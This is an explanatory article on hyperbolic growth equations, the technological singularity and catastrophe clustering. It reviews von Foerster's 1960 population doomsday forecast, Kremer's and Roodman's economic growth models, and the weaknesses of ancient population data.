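# Hyperbolic technological growth and whether catastrophes would cluster before the technological singularity

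## What are hyperbolic growth and the technological singularity?

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so steeply that its curve goes to infinity on a definite date. Some long records of world population, economic output and invention look like this. Some writers connect that date with a technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee or control.

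A further claim builds on that one and holds that the same acceleration will bring a cluster of catastrophes before the singularity. Those catastrophes might then interrupt technological progress and delay or prevent the singularity. Shovelain and Turchin (2018) argue for the first part of this claim in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*. They write that with many technological risks and fast technological growth, some catastrophe could happen soon, "even before" the singularity that appears in some models of the future.

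### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year, so that every doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself goes up as the quantity gets bigger, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. One equation covers all of these cases:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

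Here y is the quantity, t is time, a is a positive constant that sets the pace, and B is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with y. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, a·y^B. If B is −1, growth is linear. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the quantity doubles its growth rate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts B at about 0.55 for gross world product, the world's total annual economic output, since 10,000 BCE. At that value, the growth rate rises by nearly half each time output doubles.

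For any B above zero the equation has this solution:

y = [aB(t* − t)]^(−1/B)

The singularity date, t*, is when y becomes infinite. Under the growth equation, y^(−B) falls by a constant aB every year, so it reaches zero at a finite date, and y is infinite when y^(−B) is zero. The growth rate at time t is 1/[B(t* − t)], so it depends only on B and the time left until t*.

If B = 1, a quantity 100 years before the singularity is growing at 1% a year. It doubles by the time 50 years are left, and doubles again by the time 25 are left. After ten doublings, it is 1,024 times its starting level and about five weeks remain. Exponential growth from the same starting rate would multiply it by about 2.7 over the whole century.

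| Time left | Hyperbolic level (B = 1) | Hyperbolic growth rate per year | Exponential level | Linear level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 years | 2 | 2% | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| 25 years | 4 | 4% | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10% | 2.46 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 100 | 100% | 2.69 | 1.99 |
| about 5 weeks | 1,024 | 1,024% | 2.72 | 2.0 |

For the first half-century the hyperbolic and exponential columns are not far apart, and someone with rough historical data could easily confuse them. Nearly all of the gap between them opens in the last few years. Exponential growth also passes every bound eventually, but *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes the economist Robert Solow's remark that it is quite another thing to claim that a quantity will exceed any stated bound "before Christmas".

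A system with a positive B has parts that interact. Roodman takes this point from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. If the populations of two islands each grow at 1% a year, their combined population also grows at 1%, even if the islands have no contact. Exponential growth therefore doesn't require contact between the parts of a system. With a positive B, the two islands together must grow faster than either would alone, so something must pass between them. This is usually thought to be ideas, since people on both islands can use what someone on one of them discovers.

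Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that even very weak feedback produces a singularity date, as long as the growth rate rises with some positive power of the level. Only feedback weaker than every such power can avoid it. In one case that Kendiukhov (2020) works through in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, so it keeps getting steeper but is finite on every date. However, raising that logarithm to any power above one brings the singularity date back, as Sandberg notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Evidence that growth has accelerated therefore does not by itself show that the curve has a t*.

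Some writers use "hyperbolic" only for B = 1 and call growth with other positive values of B "superexponential". In a comment on the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that the important question is whether B is above zero, because a value between zero and one also sends the curve to infinity. Using "hyperbolic" for any positive B is more convenient for a claim about singularity dates.

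### The equation's singularity and the machines' singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation stops giving finite answers, as the growth equation does at t*. The technological singularity is an idea about machines that developed largely separately from that equation.

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 I. J. Good proposed a mechanism based on an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes both men but thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge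 considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He chose the word because it is a point "where our models must be discarded", and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil's singularity falls around 2045, according to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Kurzweil starts from a general law of acceleration, in which each stage of technology supplies better methods for building the next and success attracts more resources. Sandberg reports that when Kurzweil put this into equations, he got a double exponential. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out faster growth because he thought infinite information was unlikely. The equations behind the best-known singularity forecast therefore contain no singularity date, although Kurzweil also charted evolutionary milestones along a curve that does have one.

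None of these ideas requires an infinite quantity. Good's argument requires only a finite level of ability, enough for a machine to design machines better than people do. Sandberg describes a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine ability rises in a straight line, starting far below the human range and then passing through it. The rise would look sudden to onlookers who notice only the last stretch, even though it never accelerates.

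Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it goes to infinity in finite time. His model contains both. While people design the machines, the designers' skill is fixed and machine ability grows exponentially. Once machines become the better designers, they take over the work. Machine ability is then both what is being improved and the skill used to improve it, so B jumps from 0 to 1. Kendiukhov assumes that machine ability doubles every 18 months under human design and that people start out 100 times more able than machines. The weak singularity then comes after about ten years, and the strong one a little over two years later. He uses processor speed as a stand-in for intelligence and means the figures as an illustration, so I would not treat them as a forecast.

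The strong definition appeals to modellers because they can use it without agreeing on a test for human-level intelligence. A curve that goes to infinity will first pass whatever threshold such a test might set.

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Four describe a process or its product: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, and the emergence of superintelligence. Three others define the singularity as a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, a shift to a new form of organisation, or a crisis brought on by growing complexity. An eighth places it at the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth begins to slow, so people who agree that the singularity is near may disagree about whether growth will then speed up or slow down. Only the ninth meaning, infinite progress, matches the equation, and Sandberg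 adds that few if any people find it plausible. He complains that the shared word has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of fitting t* to old population figures and then treating it as the date when superhuman machines will arrive.

### What might happen at a singularity date

Population and output cannot become infinite, so a curve that fits the past well but reaches infinity on a particular date needs some interpretation. There are currently three interpretations.

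One reading is that the explosion is real but stops short of infinity. Roodman observes that innovations take time to spread, and time lags alone are enough to keep a quantity finite. It could still become enormous, and he considers AI the most plausible cause. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives this reading a checkable threshold of more than 30% annual growth in gross world product. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55, growth passes 30% six or seven years before t*.

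Johansen and Sornette prefer to interpret t* as a change of regime, like a phase transition in physics, in which behaviour changes abruptly. Growth could go in different directions after such a change. According to HSE University, Andrey Korotayev expects the long acceleration to turn into a slowdown. In Roodman's simulation of a growing economy that uses up its natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses.

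The most deflationary reading of the singularity is that the model is about to fail. Sandberg compares this with gravity, where Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain singularities, which physicists take as marks of where the theory stops applying. A growth model can likewise describe the past accurately and break down near t* because some factor it omits has become important. Johansen and Sornette treat t* as a rough guide to when a change of regime will come, but a model that merely fails may do so at any time before t*. For example, the growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, more than half a century before von Foerster's date.

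The claim about catastrophes depends heavily on which reading is right. If the explosion is real, a catastrophe has to happen before it does. If t* marks a change of regime, a catastrophe might be that change. According to Sandberg, François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who found hyperbolic growth in many technologies, expected in 1975 that it would end through either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe. If the model is about to fail, t* sets no deadline for anything, and judging how dangerous the coming decades are will require looking at the technologies themselves.

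### Catastrophes, hazard rates and two kinds of cluster

In this claim, a catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or halts technological progress for years. Extinction is the extreme case. Shovelain and Turchin call an event that stops technological progress without killing everybody a "smaller global catastrophe", whether or not civilisation later rebuilds.

Whether a catastrophe comes "before" the singularity can depend on how it is classified. Vinge lists human extinction among the possible results of the singularity, which would put the catastrophe after it. Shovelain and Turchin include AI with goals at odds with human ones among the technologies that might cause a catastrophe first. A self-improving machine that killed its makers would fit either description, so anyone arguing that catastrophes come first should classify that case the same way throughout.

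The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet (or, in a series of catastrophes, none since the last one). In Shovelain and Turchin's simplest case, it stays at 10% a year. The chance of getting through 28 years without a catastrophe is then 0.9^28, or about 5%, so the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 95%. They also consider 100 groups, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. The combined hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, and the accumulated chance of a disaster reaches 10% after a century and 95% after 3,000 years. In both cases the accumulated probability approaches 100% even though the hazard rate stays constant, so it is a poor sign of rising danger.

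For catastrophes to bunch together, the hazard rate must rise, as it might if more and more people could get hold of dangerous tools. The average wait for a catastrophe is 100 years if the chance is a steady 1% a year, and ten years if it is 10%. As the rate rose, catastrophes would come closer and closer together even though none caused another. In contagion, by contrast, one catastrophe makes the next more likely. For example, a war might destroy hospitals and food supplies, and an epidemic might then spread through the survivors.

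Contagion and bunching can produce similar-looking clusters. Preventing the first catastrophe in a cluster would make the later ones less likely under contagion, but not under bunching, where the general level of danger drives them. Contagion also doesn't require technology to accelerate, so a string of disasters in which each set off the next would be weak evidence that danger rises towards a singularity. Shovelain and Turchin say that they left interactions between risks out of their model, so they predict bunching. Their prediction follows from exponential technological growth and doesn't require a singularity date.

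Chance also produces clusters. With a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, almost one in five gaps between catastrophes lasts two years or less. Two disasters in quick succession could therefore reflect a rising hazard, contagion, or chance alone, and distinguishing these explanations requires a longer record or knowledge of what caused the disasters.

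## Did world population grow hyperbolically?

World population grew roughly hyperbolically for about three centuries, but its growth slowed decades before the predicted singularity. The claim that it had grown this way for two thousand years comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960, in *Science*), which fitted a hyperbola to population data and dated the singularity to Friday 13 November 2026.

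### The 1960 calculation

Population models for animals usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. If the coalitions grow large enough, the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. Each additional person strengthens the coalition, which improves living conditions and raises the growth rate. Economists later built a similar feedback between population and ideas into their growth models.

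The three authors made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people, so 1/k is the feedback exponent B. The solution is:

N = K/(t* − t)^k

They didn't assume a value for k, because they wanted the data to show how strong the feedback was. A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after they had thrown out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit had these values:

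- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

B is therefore about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, also found that the yearly increase depended on the square of the population, which is the same as B = 1.

The 0.87 in the date corresponds to mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a particular day must have been a joke.

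But the authors were confident about the year. They claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, their equation gave 200,000 people a million years ago, which they didn't see as a problem, and a first person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the assumption about communication would lose some of its meaning that far back.

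### What von Foerster meant by it

The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional, saying that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) added that the calculation assumed humanity would avoid large-scale disasters such as nuclear war. The magazine also reported that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite.

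He was addressing the debate over whether food supplies could keep up with population. He and his coauthors sided with the optimists, since technology had kept people fed for more than 100 generations and would probably do so for at least three more. But they concluded that nothing would then stop the growth, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Even that would have come very late, since one day before t* the equation gives about 62 trillion people, which still leaves each of them about two square metres of land.

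The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Because nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to reduce births, cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. The paper mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion others had made, but didn't say how the mechanism should work.

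The historian Alan MacEachern looked for an answer in von Foerster's papers. He writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly admitted how much of the article was a performance. A pregnant woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that women without reliable birth control had no real choice about having children, and he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. MacEachern found nothing in the papers in favour of coercion. He suggests that von Foerster may have been betting that women would have fewer children if they were free to choose.

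### The dispute in *Science*

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to MacEachern's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026). MacEachern adds that many commentators took the paper as a joke about fears of overpopulation. Von Foerster wrote the replies, although all three authors signed them. He prepared a withering answer to one letter before learning that the letter was a joke.

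In 1962 Harold Dorn predicted in *Science* that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. The forecasters published another reply that year, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In demography, a projection is a calculation of what would happen if certain trends continued, while a forecast also includes the claim that they will.

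Demographers also objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This rules out an infinite population, but the equation's doubling time is about half the time left before t*, so it only falls below nine months in the last year and a half. A more realistic limit is growth of 25% a year, which would require a quarter of all people to have a baby every year and nobody to die. The equation reaches that rate about four years before t*. Both limits apply too late to explain why the real population left the curve in the twentieth century.

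### The record leaves the curve

The forecast did not fail quickly. *Papers on World Population* by Umpleby lists two later articles in *Science* that returned to it, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). World population was indeed still ahead of the forecast in 1987. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the years in which world population passed several round numbers, and most of the rows below compare those with the equation.

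| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Actual compared with equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1800 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 20% above |
| 1927 | 1.88 | 2.0 | 7% above |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 | 14% above |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | 7% above |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 71% below |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 79% below |

Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the equation in 1994. MacEachern says it began falling behind the forecasts around 1993, so the two roughly agree on the timing.

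The equation's growth rate had diverged from the actual rate much earlier. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, although other estimates put the peak as late as 1968. The equation gives only 1.55% for 1963, so population was pulling ahead of the curve. Growth then slowed while the equation's growth rate continued to climb. Between 1974 and 1987, the actual population rose by 25%, but the equation's population rose by 32%. Because population had built up a lead in the 1960s, the forecast of the total still looked accurate for about two decades despite this slowdown.

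### Why growth slowed

The world population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. Most of the acceleration came from falling death rates, as the economic demographer Dean Spears explained to Popular Science. Women were not having many more children, but sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more of those children alive. But a death rate can't fall below zero, so this source of acceleration has to run out. After that, the growth rate could keep rising only if the birth rate rose, and the birth rate would have to rise without limit to follow the hyperbola.

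Instead, the birth rate fell as contraception became easier to get, more women had an education and a job, and more families lived in cities, where children are less useful as workers than on a farm. China and India also coerced people into having fewer children, but Spears thinks births would probably have fallen without coercion.

Spears says there was never any reason to expect such fast growth to continue, and that population experts knew this in 1960. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen is more forgiving because nobody knew then that growth was about to peak. These views are compatible, since a demographer could know that the acceleration had to end without knowing when.

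The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is close to the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues asked for. So world population stopped growing hyperbolically without a catastrophe, mainly because parents had fewer children. This is a counterexample to the idea that only a disaster can stop hyperbolic growth before its singularity date. It doesn't show that technological growth would slow as gently, because birth rates have no direct counterpart in a machine that improves itself.

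In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled a technological singularity, because fewer additional people meant fewer additional researchers. He thinks AI might revive the singularity by turning money into researchers.

### Did the hyperbola begin only around 1700?

Von Foerster's equation treats two millennia of population growth as a single process. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls its description of the years from 1 to 1958 "extremely accurate". The physicist Victor Yakovenko tested this in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using newer estimates that run from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots one divided by the population against time. On this plot, a hyperbola with B = 1 is a straight line that reaches zero at t*. From about 1800 to 2000, the data follow a straight line that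 reaches zero in 2030 when extended. After 2000, the points curve above the line.

The earlier data need a different curve. Yakovenko fits everything before 1700 with this equation:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

T and C are constants. The first term is ordinary exponential growth, and the second is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. The first term dominates while the population is small. T is 2,800 years, so early growth was about 0.04% a year and the population took nearly two thousand years to double. (The abstract gives 2,080 years, but the rest of the paper's figures match 2,800.) Population began to grow noticeably faster than exponentially after about 3000 BCE. On the fitted curve, the second term overtakes the first in 1191, at a population of 390 million.

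Around 1700 the yearly increase roughly quadrupled. The equation then keeps the same form, but T falls to 593 years and C to about a quarter of its earlier value, and growth soon becomes almost purely hyperbolic. Yakovenko therefore starts the hyperbolic period at 1700. But the older curve also has feedback and a singularity date (3130), so it counts as hyperbolic under the broader definition, at least in its later centuries. The change around 1700 brought t* forward by 1,100 years.

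This undermines von Foerster's claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. Someone in 1700 who fitted Yakovenko's curve to today's estimates of population up to then would have put t* in 3130, and could not have known that the date was about to move. A singularity date depends on the equation's constants, which can change if the way people live changes.

The two fits also disagree about the distant past. For the year 1, von Foerster's equation gives about 95 million people and Yakovenko's gives about 190 million. For the year 1000, they give about 190 million and 340 million. By the 1690s they nearly agree, at a little under 600 million. Von Foerster and his colleagues measured their 7% accuracy against the estimates they had in 1960, and newer estimates support their curve only for the last few centuries before it failed. But the newer estimates for years before 1800 come from a single historical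 reconstruction, so the sharp break around 1700 may look different in another one.

Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for every additional billion people. This is weak evidence of a cause, since any two quantities that accelerated over the same three centuries would tend to rise together. More people also burn more fuel, an effect his own model includes. Cohen instead attributes much of the population boom to cheap, calorie-rich crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize.

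### Two ways to round off the curve

Several physicists have altered the hyperbola near t* to keep the population finite. Sergei Kapitsa proposed this version in 1996:

dN/dt = C/[(t* − t)² + τ²]

The new constant, τ, is measured in years. Long before t* it makes almost no difference, and the population follows a hyperbola. Close to t* it stops the denominator from reaching zero, so the yearly increase peaks at t* and then shrinks. After t* the population grows more and more slowly and levels off at twice its size at t*.

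Kapitsa first expected the yearly increase to peak around 2007 and later revised this to 2000, by which time the increase had already begun to fall. Yakovenko objects that Kapitsa's peak must coincide with the singularity of the earlier hyperbola, which the straight-line plot puts in 2030. The objection is a good one, because even 2007 is earlier than the singularity in von Foerster's fit by more than three times that fit's margin of error.

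Yakovenko rounds off the population itself instead of its yearly increase:

N = C/√[(t* − t)² + τ²]

With τ at 32 years, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. He suggests that growth had to stop accelerating once its timescale shrank to the length of a human life.

There are good reasons to doubt this forecast. The decline mirrors the rise only because Yakovenko chose a symmetrical formula, and the data contain no decline from which to estimate its speed. The 2030 date also depends partly on the formula. Yakovenko accepts that dates of 2040 and 2050, which Johansen and Sornette tried, fit the data up to 2000 fairly well, but he rejects them because his formula then can't match population after 2000. Although his curve fits total population well, its percentage growth peaks around 1998, at about 1.6% a year, whereas actual growth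 peaked in the 1960s at a higher rate.

World population may already be above Yakovenko's maximum. Popular Science put it at around 8.3 billion in October 2026, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko notes that the UN has been moving that date earlier, and he says a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings. That is fair for his finding that hyperbolic growth has ended, which the data since 2000 clearly support, but the data don't yet show a peak.

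### The date passes

The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse expected November 13 to pass uneventfully and urged scientists to study past failed predictions before making claims about future threats, according to Nigerian Tribune's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026).

Friday 13 November 2026 then passed without the predicted catastrophe. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reports that Ars Technica attributed this to population growth not continuing to accelerate. Von Foerster's model was hyperbolic, although UA.News calls it exponential. An exponential curve does not reach infinity at any finite date, so it could not have produced his prediction.

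## Has the world economy grown hyperbolically?

World economic growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, but it stopped accelerating in the 1970s. Records from before about 1700 are too poor to show whether output followed a hyperbola. Output could have kept growing hyperbolically after population stopped doing so, because income per person can keep rising when births fall, and a richer world can pay for more research.

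### The loop between people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the best-known explanation of the acceleration. He assumed that a larger population produces more ideas and that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that the level of technology limits how many people the land can feed. In such a world, population growth soon uses up any rise in income from better technology (Collins, 2013, *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*).

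The growth equation follows in a few steps. Let P be population and A the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last, and output is A·P^α with α below 1. Income per person is output divided by P. Population grows or shrinks until that income equals the subsistence level, m:

A·P^(α−1) = m, so P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, population rises with the cube of A, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Now suppose that everyone has the same small chance of finding an improvement, so that technology's growth rate is g·P, where g is a constant. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

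(dP/dt)/P = [g/(1−α)]·P

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the growth equation with B = 1. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimates of B from population data include 1.03 and 1.22.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World after the last ice age, and the places that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a curve fitted to world totals, because it compares several separate histories.

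The simple version assumes that a person today is as likely to improve technology by 1% as a person in the Stone Age was. A more general equation for producing ideas drops that assumption. Ben Garfinkel discusses it in the comments on his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*:

dA/dt = a·P^b·A^c

Here b measures how much extra people add to the search for ideas, and c measures how existing technology affects it. Kremer's simple version has b = 1 and c = 1. If c is negative, each advance makes the next one harder. Combining this equation with the Malthusian one gives:

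B = b − (1−α)(1−c)

With b = 1 and α at two-thirds, B stays above zero as long as c is above −2, so growth can stay hyperbolic even if innovation gets much harder as technology advances. But Roodman converts an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on modern American data, into a c of −2.1. That makes B about −0.03, which implies roughly exponential growth. Garfinkel likewise warns that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when its key parameter is estimated from recent data. However, data from modern American research may be a poor guide to innovation in ancient farming societies.

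In Roodman's own economic model, growth still explodes when ideas get harder to find, mainly because natural resources have a weight of only 0.1 in production, while the calculation above gives land a weight of a third. At 0.1, growth explodes unless c is below −9, and he estimates c at −3 for this model. If natural resources had a weight of a third, the threshold would be −2 and an explosion would no longer be guaranteed. Whether the theory predicts accelerating growth therefore depends on how tightly land limits production.

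### When richer people stop having more children

In Kremer's loop, better technology leads to more people. This stops once technology improves faster than population can grow, because income then rises above subsistence, and richer parents have tended to have fewer children. In a reply to Roodman, a reader points out that Kremer adjusted his model for this.

After the loop breaks, population grows at some rate n that no longer rises with output. In the general equation, technology's growth rate is a·P^b/A^(1−c). This rate is constant only when P^b and A^(1−c) grow at the same rate, so for any c below 1 it settles at b·n/(1−c). Technology then grows exponentially as long as population does, and its growth rate falls towards zero if population stops growing.

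This could explain why income per person has grown steadily in the richest countries for about 150 years, although world output accelerated over the previous 10,000. Davidson gives this explanation for both trends. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* does too, and adds that growth could accelerate again if higher output went back to increasing the population.

American history doesn't fit this account neatly. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, yet income per person has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Income growth may have held up because a growing share of people became researchers, or because Americans also use ideas from abroad. But a rising share of researchers can only postpone the slowdown, because the share can't go above 100%.

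### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Kremer worked mainly with population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman fitted gross world product instead, because he considers output a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. His preferred series, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

The population figures before modern times come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates for the period before 1500 cover only the years 1 and 1000. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although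 historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer. People lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the output series before then mostly tracks population and gives little independent support to a hyperbola already found in the population data.

Earlier writers generally drew a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error. Roodman built the departures into the growth process:

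growth rate = s·y^B + δ + ε

The constant s sets the pace of growth, δ is a steady gain or loss, and ε is a random shock at each moment. A shock changes y, which changes the growth rate, so a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. In one of 20 simulated histories, output goes to infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories.

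Roodman hoped that the shocks would make a singularity possible without making it inevitable, but they didn't. Starting from output in 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. This tiny number depends entirely on the equation being right, and so does his margin of 16 years either side of the median date of 2047. Other choices of data give different dates:

| Data | B | Median singularity date |
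|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, about one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Preferred output data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad DeLong's output data, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
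| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the predicted date of the singularity, even when Roodman lowers or raises the oldest ones by a factor of 2.7. Recent figures matter much more. The median date is 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. Over those 19 years, the predicted singularity came only three years closer. We would expect the date to recede like this if the economy were growing exponentially. One of the predicted dates, 2022, has already passed.

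The equation fits income per person very poorly. Actual income barely changed for millennia and then rose sharply, but in the median simulated history it becomes infinite by 6600 BCE.

### Where output left the curve

Roodman also tested whether later output would have surprised someone using the equation in the past. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the following 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he had added each earlier observation before testing the next. Since 1990, four observations in a row have been low relative to the simulations.

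If the shocks were independent, as the equation assumes, high and low results wouldn't cluster like this. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies. The equation's errors for these two periods go in opposite directions, so they partly cancel. They are also hard to see on a graph that fits 12,000 years and a 46,000-fold rise in output into a few centimetres.

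By ordinary standards, world output has recently fallen far short of Roodman's smooth curve. The curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times world output in 2007. To be on it in 2026, the world economy would have had to grow by more than 8% a year since 2019, but it has grown by about 3% a year.

### How much of the ancient record is guesswork?

Garfinkel tested the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

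Figures for still earlier dates are worse. Kremer relied partly on Edward Deevey, whose estimates, Hanson (2000) complains, were never peer reviewed and cite no other sources. Hanson replaced them with newer ones, but Roodman found that one of the replacements seemed to contain a large arithmetical error. Its author published a figure of half a million people, but the area and density he assumed give 9.65 million.

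Even if Kremer's figures were correct, they would not follow B = 1 closely. Equitable Growth lists his population estimates, which give the growth rates below. If the growth rate were proportional to population, the last column would be the same in every row.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BCE | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 1.98% |
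| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 1.33% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.21% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.28% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.38% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 0.55% |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% | 0.55% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% | 0.31% |

Growth in the first millennium BCE was nearly three times as fast as in the millennium that followed, even though the later population was larger. Steady acceleration appears only after the year 1000. The growth rate is still much higher in the last row than in the first, so the long-run rise is real, but comparing two distant dates reveals little about how growth changed between them.

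Whether growth accelerated before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate of the population in the year 1. In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that an error of a factor of 1.5 in that estimate would matter. With Kremer's figure of 170 million, the population grew by an average of 0.04% a year before the year 1 and 0.06% a year from then until 1500. If the true figure was 250 million, growth was slightly slower after the year 1 than before it. Roodman's source for uncertainty ranges gives an error of up to 75% in either direction for that year.

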